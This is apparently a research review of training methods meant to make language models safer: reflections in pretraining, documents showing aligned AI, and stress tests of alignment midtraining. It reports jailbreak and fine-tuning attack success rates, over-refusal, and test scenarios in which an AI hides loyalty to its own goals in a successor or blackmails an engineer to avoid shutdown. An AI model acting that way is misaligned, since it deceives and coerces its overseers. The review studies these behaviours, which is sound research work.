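In smaller models, with 360 million parameters, frequent reflections worked best. Prefilling succeeded 21% of the time with segments of up to 100 words, 27% with 200, 39% with 300 and 33% with 1,000. GCG also succeeded least often at 100 words, but its success rate followed no steady trend beyond that. The experiment therefore supports using short segments, but doesn't reliably show how attack success changes with length.

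### Benign fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GSM8K for five passes and then tested it on DirectHarm4. They used GSM8K alone, with 200 of their own post-training examples mixed in, and with reflections added. Attack success rates are in percent.

| Model | Plain GSM8K | With 200 examples | With reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 17.2 | 0.5 | 25.8 |
| SafeLM | 56.0 | 8.3 | 55.9 |
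| Reflections in pretraining only | 20.0 | 1.3 | 8.6 |
| Reflections in post-training only | 60.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reflections in both | 41.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

After fine-tuning on plain GSM8K, the full method had more than twice the ordinary model's attack success rate. This is probably because the model relied on writing reflections to stay safe, and training on thousands of mathematics answers without reflections taught it to omit them. Including reflections in pretraining still helped, since the rate was higher, at 60.1%, when they were added only in post-training. The method reduces the success of fine-tuning attacks only if the provider controls the fine-tuning data. Even then, mixing in 200 examples protected the ordinary model almost as well.

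After fine-tuning on harmful answers without reflections, every model had an attack success rate of at least 80%. When reflections were added to that data, the rate was 0.1% or lower for every model, including the one that had not been trained on reflections before. The fine-tuning data evidently taught the models to stop, so pretraining made no measurable difference.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that reflections in pretraining need matching post-training and do not survive fine-tuning that leaves them out. They tried to make the reflections harder to forget by adding a hint of about 15 words, written by a 20-billion-parameter model, on what the next segment would cover. Prefilling attacks then succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but fine-tuning on plain GSM8K still raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 33.5%. They assume that customers reach the model only through the provider's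 service and leave the protection of freely downloadable models to future work.

### General capability

The general score below averages six multiple-choice tests: both sets of ARC, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA. AlpacaEval consists of everyday requests. Its win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model, and helpfulness is the share of requests the model answered without refusing. IFEval checks instructions that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas, and has a strict and a loose score. All figures are percentages.

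| Model | General | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval helpfulness | IFEval, strict / loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 47.6 | 23.3 | 93.7 | 27.4 / 28.3 |
| SafeLM | 51.7 | 38.0 | 88.7 | 13.1 / 13.3 |
| Reflections | 46.8 | 22.3 | 96.0 | 28.1 / 30.3 |
| Reflections with hints | 48.8 | 22.3 | 92.7 | 28.3 / 30.3 |

The comparison between the ordinary model and the one with reflections is close to fair, because both had the same source text and the reflections would change the number of training tokens by only a few percent. The 0.8-point difference in the general score is about what two runs of the same recipe might show by chance. The reflections could still cause a loss of one or two points, and the average would hide a larger loss on a single test.

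Guessing would score 28.3% on average, so the ordinary model was about 19 points above chance, and 0.8 points is 4% of that margin. The margin on CommonsenseQA may be close to zero, since SafeLM's models of the same size did no better than chance there. SafeLM's losses, if they were real, appeared on tests that require the model to work out an answer or recall a fact without options, and none of the six tests here does that.

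SafeLM's higher general score probably reflects its larger training budget. Li and colleagues attribute its low IFEval score to severe over-refusal, citing its refusal to write a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style. But its helpfulness was only five points below the ordinary model's, which is too small a gap to explain an IFEval score half the ordinary model's. Different post-training data is a more likely cause.

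### Refusing safe requests

Like Alpaca, AlpacaEval is an easy test of over-refusal. The model's safety verdicts are more informative. Each answer begins with a verdict on the request, so marking a safe request as unsafe would probably lead to a refusal. On four public safety collections, the model with reflections in both pretraining and post-training marked 44% of safe requests as unsafe, compared with 34% when reflections appeared only in post-training. On XSTest, the figures were 17% and 7%.

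The classifier that labelled the corpus made similar mistakes, marking 37% of the safe requests in the four collections as unsafe. The language model apparently learned this tendency from the classifier, so a better classifier might reduce the problem.

False alarms can also cut off a long answer. If each segment had a 1% chance of being wrongly labeled "Unsafe", a ten-segment answer would stop early about 10% of the time. Tests with short answers would hardly detect this.

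### Cost, and a simpler rival

The ratio $M/3N$ implies that labelling the corpus with a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier takes about 12% as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues report that labelling 100 billion tokens took about 3,200 hours on H200 chips, though this may include writing the hints. Pretraining itself would take about 900 hours at the speed Tice and colleagues achieved on similar chips.

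A reflection of about five tokens after every 100 words would make an answer roughly 4% longer, which would add far less computation than SafeBeam does.

A provider could also run Qwen3Guard directly on the answers. It classified responses slightly more accurately than the language model did (93.8% against 90.6%, on a measure that balances safe and unsafe cases), and fine-tuning the language model can't change it. Running it would add about a third to the computation per token for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but less than 1% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Built-in reflections would have a clear advantage when users can download the model and discard the classifier, but those users can also remove the reflections by fine-tuning.

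## Documents that show AI systems behaving well

Tice and colleagues wanted to influence how a model acts when it has a chance to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. They added documents about AI systems facing such choices to the pretraining text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. When about 1% of the text showed AI systems behaving well, the base model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without those documents. After post-training, the average score on seven capability benchmarks was about two to five points lower, depending on when the documents appeared in training. Scores on some individual benchmarks fell by 11 points, and it is unclear whether the documents caused this.

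### Learning how an AI is expected to act

Web text contains a lot about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on their makers and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model that learns to predict this text also learns how the AI systems in it behave. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an AI assistant, and it may behave like the AI systems it read about. If so, warnings about misaligned AI could help cause misalignment. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

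They define the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when a prompt asks it to act as a particular character. The mixture formula for labelled text gives one way to picture it. If $k$ is a type of AI character, then

$$p(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{AI})=\sum_k p(k\mid\text{AI})\;p(\text{misaligned}\mid k)$$

Suppose a model has learned that 40% of AI characters are schemers, who take the misaligned action 90% of the time, and that the other 60% take it 10% of the time. It will then predict the misaligned action in $0.36+0.06=42\%$ of cases. If new documents reduce the learned share of schemers to 5%, the figure drops to 14%. The model can still predict how a schemer behaves, so in principle it loses no knowledge. This is only an illustration, since the experiment measured the models' answers and did not look for such a mixture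 inside them.

### The questions and the documents

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote 4,174 test questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action.

One question comes from *AI 2027*, an online scenario about the near future of AI. The question gives the model the task of designing its own successor. The model can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The model is told that it is an AI and asked to answer with the letter A or B. Every question appears in eight versions, which combine four wordings with both orders of the options.

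Of these questions, 2,671 come from articles, blogs and podcasts. For each one, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents look like research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, stories or film summaries. The models were instructed to explain what the AI did, why it did it and why it rejected the alternative, without repeating the test options word for word. The other 1,503 questions come from an AI safety textbook and have no matching documents.

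Tice and colleagues trained four main models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary web and midtraining data. The second and third each had about 5.5 billion tokens of documents added throughout training, aligned for one model and misaligned for the other. For the fourth, they used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI and repeated other pages from the same corpus to replace it. The filter removed pages that mentioned AI companies or terms such as "large language models", and pages that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a good deal of ordinary writing about software, biology and the military.

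### Misalignment rates

The table also includes models that were given the documents late in training. "Midtraining" models had them only in their midtraining data. For "End", the researchers trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from new documents. The last two columns show results on the article questions after identical post-training, first without a system prompt and then with one that calls the model a helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) assistant. All figures are percentages.

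| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no prompt | Post-trained, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned documents, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned documents, midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned documents, end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
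| Aligned documents, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned documents, midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned documents, end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing discussion of AI. On the article questions, the base model's rate fell from 45% to 31% with filtering and to 9% with aligned documents throughout. On the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, aligned documents reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. Combining the two methods gave slightly lower rates in the base model, but after post-training the filter added little.

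The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. Every question appears in both orders, so a model that guessed or always picked the first option would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The baseline's rate of 45% is close to that, and it favoured one position more strongly than any other model did. Part of its 14-point gap to the filtered model may therefore reflect unreliable answering rather than anything it learned about AI. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate only to 51%, also close to chance, and had no effect on the textbook questions. The versions given these documents late in training are better evidence that misaligned documents can teach misalignment, since they chose the misaligned action well over half the time on both sets of questions.

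A system prompt saying only that the model was an AI assistant raised the post-trained baseline's rate on the article questions from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model stayed at 31%. This fits the hypothesis, because only the baseline had seen much text about how AI systems behave. But the same prompt lowered the rate of Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, from 44% to 30%. Meta's post-training may have taught it to connect the word "assistant" with good behaviour.

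### After post-training, and with a late start

Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs, roughly a tenth of them about safety. This narrowed the gap between the models but did not close it. With the HHH prompt, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned documents throughout.

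Without that prompt, post-training raised the misalignment rate of the models trained with aligned documents, from 9% to 13% with documents throughout pretraining and from 1% to 15% with documents at the end. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which deal with deception and power-seeking, and the post-training safety examples, which deal mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text.

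Surprisingly, the model that saw misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned than the baseline after post-training (27% versus 35%). As with the models trained on 4chan text, early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to suppress. But late exposure to the same kind of documents raised the final rate to about 45%. The model that saw them throughout also became much less misaligned early in midtraining, even though it was still seeing them just as often. The researchers have no clear explanation, and each model comes from a single pretraining run, so this could be a quirk of that run.

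Adding aligned documents only at the end of training took a tenth as many documents and worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, at least without a system prompt. The final rates were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. The paper describes the end stage as the last 1% of base-model training, but one billion tokens out of 551 billion is about 0.2%. Adding documents in midtraining gave only about half the improvement of adding them throughout, with a final rate of 24.2%, so the rates show no steady trend with timing.

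The late versions are also cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of documents, so the half billion needed for a late start would cost about $250. They estimated that a full training run costs about $35,000. Other developers could add the documents to models they have already pretrained.

However, low rates on this test don't require special documents. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 15.2% without a system prompt and 13.3% with the HHH prompt. It shares most of its post-training data with these models, but it had far more pretraining, and its developers' recipe also includes reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that stronger conventional training can achieve most of the same reduction.

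### Seven capability benchmarks

Tice and colleagues tested capability on seven benchmarks after post-training. PopQA tests recall of facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. CUTE tests whether a model understands how words are spelled, for example by having it swap letters. The scores are proportions, so a difference of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Filtered | Aligned, throughout | Aligned, midtraining | Aligned, end |
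|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ARC Easy | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PIQA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| IFEval | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Published average | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

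The paper gives the reduction in average performance as "at most" 4 percentage points, which matches the difference between the rounded averages. The individual scores give a larger gap. They add up to 3.45 for the baseline and 3.13 for the model with aligned documents throughout, so the difference is

$$\frac{3.45-3.13}{7}\approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6 points. The late versions lost about 2 points each. Since the individual scores are rounded too, these figures could be off by a few tenths of a point.

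Results on individual tests differed widely from those averages. When the documents were included throughout training, scores fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on ARC Easy and from 0.66 to 0.55 on PIQA. Sampling error would explain only about 0.02 of the drop on ARC Easy and 0.03 on PIQA. Random guessing would score 0.50 on PIQA, so the model lost more than two-thirds of its margin over chance on that test.

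The baseline's 66% on PIQA is surprisingly low, since the 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained averaged 77% after less than half as much training. The test format may have kept all the scores in this experiment from reflecting the models' knowledge. If so, the drop to 55% could come from trouble with the format rather than from weaker knowledge of everyday physics. Scoring each model by which answer text it gives a higher probability would help separate the two explanations.

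The late versions did worst on MMLU, both scoring 0.47 compared with 0.53 for the baseline. That drop removes about a fifth of the baseline's margin over chance, and sampling error on a test of that size is about 1 point. Tice and colleagues nevertheless write that MMLU and IFEval "remain largely consistent" and conclude that alignment pretraining does not obviously harm factual recall. This is reasonable for the model trained with documents throughout, which scored 0.51, but it doesn't fit the late versions, which they present as most practical.

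The filtered model's small average drop on the seven benchmarks may understate the capability it lost, because none of them tests knowledge of AI. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, a member of Tice's team wrote that they did not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI from pretraining, because the model would then understand AI much less well and be less useful for alignment research and for advice about alignment.

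### Did the documents cause the losses?

Tice and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the lower scores: a web corpus tuned to some of these benchmarks, a different order of training data, and chance differences between runs. Results for six more models in their appendix help to judge these explanations. The averages below are recalculated from the individual scores.

| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven |
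|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, throughout | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.460 |
| Misaligned, midtraining | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.479 |
| Misaligned, end | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
| Filtered, aligned throughout | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.467 |
| Filtered, aligned in midtraining | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.484 |
| Filtered, aligned at end | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.477 |

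Another team built the web corpus, DCLM, and optimised it partly for performance on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost anything else could lower those scores. The results partly fit this explanation. With aligned documents throughout, the average fell by about 7 points on these four tests and by only 1 point on the other three, although one of those three, PopQA, was already so low that it could hardly fall. The filtered model is evidence against the explanation, because replacing 9.3% of the corpus lowered the average by only 1.4 points. Disturbing a good mixture is therefore unlikely to explain why adding 1% lowered it by three times as much. A direct test would be to add the same amount of synthetic text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, and check whether the same scores fell.

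Reshuffled data could explain some of the losses in the models that saw documents throughout training. The baseline's pretraining came from an earlier project, and the new models saw the web text in a different order. The researchers could measure this effect by retraining the baseline on the same text in a new order. But order can't explain the lower MMLU score of the model that saw aligned documents at the end, because that model started from the finished baseline. The extra training wasn't harmful by itself either, since a model that had the same extra training with misaligned documents scored 0.52.

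The filtered models with late aligned documents also scored 0.52 on MMLU, so the aligned content alone does not explain the loss. That leaves an interaction between the documents and the unfiltered text, or chance. The researchers could investigate this by repeating the end stage and supervised fine-tuning with several random seeds, since the two stages together use only about 5 billion tokens, roughly 1% of a full run.

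The lack of repeated runs is a fair reason for caution, but ordinary variation between runs seems too small to explain the largest drops. Madaan and colleagues' figures suggest that changing the seed would usually move a PIQA score by no more than about 1.1 points, a tenth of the 11-point drop here. However, they tested base models in a different format, and post-training may add variation. Tice and colleagues defend their misalignment results by citing research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, which also makes chance a less convincing explanation for the PIQA drop.

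All the comparisons on unfiltered text depend on one baseline run. If that run scored unusually well, every model compared with it would appear to have lost capability. The filtered models have their own control, and adding aligned documents to them changed the average score by −1.1 points when the documents appeared throughout training, +0.6 in midtraining and −0.1 at the end. This suggests a typical loss of perhaps a point or two at most. Training three more baselines would cost about $105,000 and largely settle whether the original baseline was unusual. Scoring the checkpoints saved during midtraining would cost far less and give a rough estimate of the noise, as Heineman and colleagues found for other models. Testing the base models would show whether any loss was present before post-training.

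PIQA fell by almost the same amount whether the added documents were aligned or misaligned, so good behaviour in the documents is unlikely to be the cause. GSM8K looks more worrying because it is the only test on which both models given aligned documents throughout training fell by more than sampling error. They scored 0.30 and 0.24, while both controls scored 0.35. The model given misaligned documents throughout training scored 0.37, so the quantity of added text can't explain the drop. Two runs aren't enough to establish a real loss of arithmetic ability, but GSM8K is the first result to check in a repeat experiment.

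There is some evidence from a larger model that adding these documents late in training does not reduce capability. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same aligned documents, the same amount of misaligned ones, or neither. After post-training for reasoning, the three versions did not differ significantly on GPQA or competitive programming problems. However, that post-training included a lot of mathematics and code, which may have repaired earlier damage. The documents' effect on alignment also faded in tests that looked less like them, which raises doubts about their benefit.

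### How much the test can show

The questions are close to the training documents in subject and form. Each article question had thousands of documents about a similar scenario. The textbook questions had none, but the same model wrote them and they cover many of the same risks. They also offer the same choice between two stated actions, one of which is usually easy to recognise as wrong. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test measures what a model predicts an AI should choose, which may differ from what the model would do during a long task with real tools.

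Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters to midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories matched the test less closely than the targeted documents did, and they reduced misalignment far less. The researchers suggest that many of the stories' tokens went to plot and scenery, but also that the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. The targeted documents made little difference on tests of broad personality traits such as extraversion.

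The mismatch in post-training data also prevents a fair comparison with conventional safety training. No model learned about deception or power-seeking from post-training conversations instead of pretraining documents. The researchers could test which stage works better by turning the same scenarios into example conversations, post-training the baseline on them, and comparing misalignment and capability. As with SafeLM, every model also had ordinary safety training, so the experiment can't show whether a developer could use less of it.

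Fine-tuning on harmless data did not undo the gains. After about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training. In an earlier draft, posted in December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that such fine-tuning returned the baseline to its rate before post-training and made the model with aligned documents even more aligned. They withdrew the claim when a longer run with a slightly different mixture of data did not reproduce it, and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The original pattern had looked clear, which is a reason to be careful with the other unexplained results from single runs.

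The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model that had been trained on the aligned documents answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

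Members of the same group have since tried a different kind of document. Edward James Young describes midtraining Nemotron 120B, a much larger model, on documents in which AI systems can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. The aim is to confine any bad behaviour the model learns later to that mode, and he reports that this behaviour can be made to generalise selectively. O'Brien, a co-author of the original study, says the group's related work on making an AI's character withstand later training has been modestly successful but is not ready for production.

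## Alignment documents in midtraining under heavier post-training

Tice and colleagues' least compute-intensive method, adding aligned documents only at the end of base-model training, kept most of its effect after fairly light post-training. Commercial models get far more post-training, some of which may reward behaviour that the documents discourage. Several teams tested similar documents under harsher conditions in 2026, with conflicting results. The benefit lasted best when later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents or did not favour one behaviour over another. In one controlled test, 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse the benefit. Measured capability losses were small, but most of the measurements came from models that still had the benefit or from a single benchmark.

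### Two rules for a harbour clerk

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk can follow either of two rules to assign crews to trading voyages. Under the Charter, a crew is eligible only if it has enough skill, holds any required specialty and has made fewer than three runs that week. The voyage goes to the eligible crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. Price is not a factor. The rival rule, Coin, gives the voyage to the cheapest crew.

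Suppose two equally skilled crews, Heron and Gannet, bid for a voyage. Heron has made seven runs this year and asks for 200 coins, while Gannet has made four and asks for 300. Gannet wins under the Charter rule, and Heron wins under the Coin rule. If Gannet asked for 150 coins, it would win under both rules, and the example would be ambiguous.

Training had three stages:

1. Midtraining on memos, blog posts and other documents about AI clerks who follow one of the rules, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. A control model got only ordinary text.
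2. Instruction tuning on 100 million tokens of general conversations.
3. Task fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments, each answered with a crew's name and no explanation.

The researchers used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion. They varied the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air after 190 million tokens of midtraining, tested on new assignments where the rules conflict. Each cell gives the percentage of decisions that chose the Charter's crew, then the percentage that chose the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

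| Task fine-tuning | Charter documents | Ordinary text | Coin documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 |
| 2% favour Coin | 13 / 82 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 |
| 2% favour the Charter | 92 / 5 | 77 / 9 | 38 / 46 |
| All favour the Charter | 98 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 92 / 1 |

When the post-training examples were all ambiguous, the documents largely determined which rule the model followed. Developers would hope for this result, because real post-training examples often fit more than one motive.

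Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour Coin cut the Charter model's rate from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the control. Increasing the midtraining to 1 billion tokens raised the rate only from 13% to 17%. With the same 164 examples, the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models showed no clear advantage over the control. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the documents made almost no difference even when every example was ambiguous.

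The reversal was less complete in the other direction. Baines and colleagues write that the Coin model followed the Charter after 164 Charter examples, but their own figures show it still picked the cheapest crew more often. It also followed the Charter only half as often as the control. However, each cell comes from a single training run, and at least one run was abnormal, with 38% of the Coin model's answers becoming unreadable after fine-tuning that favoured its own rule.

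Two per cent sounds like very little, but ambiguous examples carry no information about which rule is right, so those 164 examples were all the evidence that the fine-tuning contained. If a model weighed evidence as a statistician would, its odds after seeing examples $d_1,\dots,d_n$ would be

$$\frac{p(\text{Charter}\mid d)}{p(\text{Coin}\mid d)}=\frac{p(\text{Charter})}{p(\text{Coin})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(d_i\mid\text{Charter})}{p(d_i\mid\text{Coin})}$$

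An ambiguous example leaves the odds unchanged. If the documents set the starting odds at 13 to 1 for the Charter, and each contrary example is twice as likely under Coin, four contrary examples reverse the odds. On this view, 164 consistent examples would outweigh almost any starting odds the documents could set.

The formula doesn't fully explain the result of another run, in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured Coin. The opposing examples should roughly have cancelled out, yet most of the documents' effect disappeared. Direct practice at a decision may partly replace a rule the model knows only from documents.

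A developer who tested the models only by asking questions would have missed the change and judged them equally aligned. The Charter model fine-tuned on ambiguous examples and the one with 164 Coin examples did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter, and the stated preferences of both favored following rules over making a profit.

### Rules that later training left out

Developers can't demonstrate every desired behaviour in post-training, so they hope documents will cover the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues omitted two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing crews from the task fine-tuning. The documents still described all seven, and all the fine-tuning examples now favoured the Charter. On assignments that depended on the missing rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Both models followed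 the other five rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

Even that gain came partly from worked examples in the documents, in which a clerk applies a rule to a specific case. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. They also removed worked examples of every rule from the documents for Gemma 3 12B, then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous assignments. It chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the full documents and 22% for the control. Descriptions alone kept about a third of the effect. This limits the method's use for behaviour that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

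The researchers saw a steeper loss in a second invented setting, a dialect called Python 4, whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND in capitals. They midtrained three models on documents about eight such rules, then fine-tuned them on up to 1,024 chat examples, mostly programs that used only four of the rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of those four rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, use of the omitted rules fell from 60% to 24%. The fine-tuning didn't contradict the omitted rules, so a model can apparently lose part of what it learned from documents by practising the same task without using that knowledge.

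### Reinforcement learning

To study reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter documents raised Charter choices from 20% to 40% in their full results, though their text reports a gain of 34 points. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

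One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model already does successfully. Before any task training, even the version with Charter documents picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew (32% against 26%). When the model could reason first, the documents gave a moderate gain, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model often considered the Charter's rules, and sometimes quoted phrases from the documents, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway, so it had kept at least some knowledge of the Charter.

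The fading effect in OpenAI's experiment on a model similar to o4-mini came from a more realistic pipeline, although the researchers deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI doesn't give the model's parameter count. The versions with aligned, misaligned and no added documents compared as follows:

- On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study.
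- On most chat tests, the versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with neither.
- On tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

Further reinforcement learning changed the chat and agent scores more than the documents did. The researchers suggest that either aligned or misaligned documents may draw the model's attention to alignment failures and so make later training more effective. If so, the good behaviour in the aligned documents contributed little. But on a blackmail test, the model with aligned documents did better than the one with misaligned documents.

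Anthropic's clearest results came from a blackmail test, in which a model working as an agent reads e-mails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should think and behave, and on stories about AI systems acting admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After general chat training, a model with a large set of these documents chose blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% without them. The rate was still falling when the documents reached 350 million tokens.

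The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning on a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models, whose sizes are unpublished. The versions trained on constitution documents started better aligned than the baseline and stayed ahead throughout the run. But Kutasov and colleagues chose training environments that target harmlessness, so the rewards encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Their result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's, because neither team tested the other's kind of reinforcement learning.

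Kutasov and colleagues also found a strong post-training alternative to documents that needs about a hundredth as many tokens. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Misaligned choices across three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. The starting model was different, so this result doesn't show that conversations work better than documents. The researchers reported that combining the two worked better than either alone.

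### Documents about a model specification

In Model Spec Midtraining, Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents about its specification, the written rules and values it should follow, before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. The documents are meant to influence how the model generalises from those examples. Baines and colleagues repeated parts of the work, including a test of misaligned behaviour by agents, on two models with 32 billion parameters. The table compares the misalignment rates, in percent, that the original team reported for its models with the rates that Baines and colleagues measured for the same models.

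| Training | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, remeasured | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 54 | 51 | 68 | 67 |
| Good examples only | 14 | 14 | 48 | 48 |
| Documents, then good examples | 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

The benefit on Qwen2.5 is large and reproduces well. On Qwen3, the examples alone produced most of the improvement, and the documents added only 3 points when the gain was remeasured.

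Baines and colleagues then trained new versions in which some of the examples broke the specification. With 2% bad examples, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. The documents therefore protected the model, unlike in most of the harbour experiments. One difference is that the other 98% of the examples showed good behaviour instead of being ambiguous, so most of the evidence still supported the specification. With 20% bad examples, the rate reached 67%, the same as in the original assistant. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

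A test of the underlying idea gave weaker results. The researchers fine-tuned six models to like cream cheese, after training them on documents that linked this taste either to affordability or to America. If the documents shape what a model learns from the fine-tuning, the two together should have more effect than their separate effects added up. For a trait $T$, such as favouring America, the extra effect is

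$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{fine-tuning only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model's pro-America score is 0.40 with neither documents nor fine-tuning, 0.45 with fine-tuning only, 0.55 with documents only and 0.70 with both. The extra effect of combining them is $0.70-0.45-0.55+0.40=0.10$. Without the subtraction, a developer might credit the combination with a change that the documents caused by themselves. Across six models and two traits, the extra effect ranged from −0.04 to +0.20. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were not distinguishable from zero.

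### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animal welfare, a value that ordinary safety training rarely covers. They generated about 2,500 documents, many in the style of reports from research institutions, that link helpful and harmless AI systems with this concern. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded the models' answers to 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and other situations that affect animals.

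| Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage fell from 36 points at first to half a point at the end and was no longer significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this in their abstract, but in their list of contributions they still describe the increase in compassion as robust to later fine-tuning.

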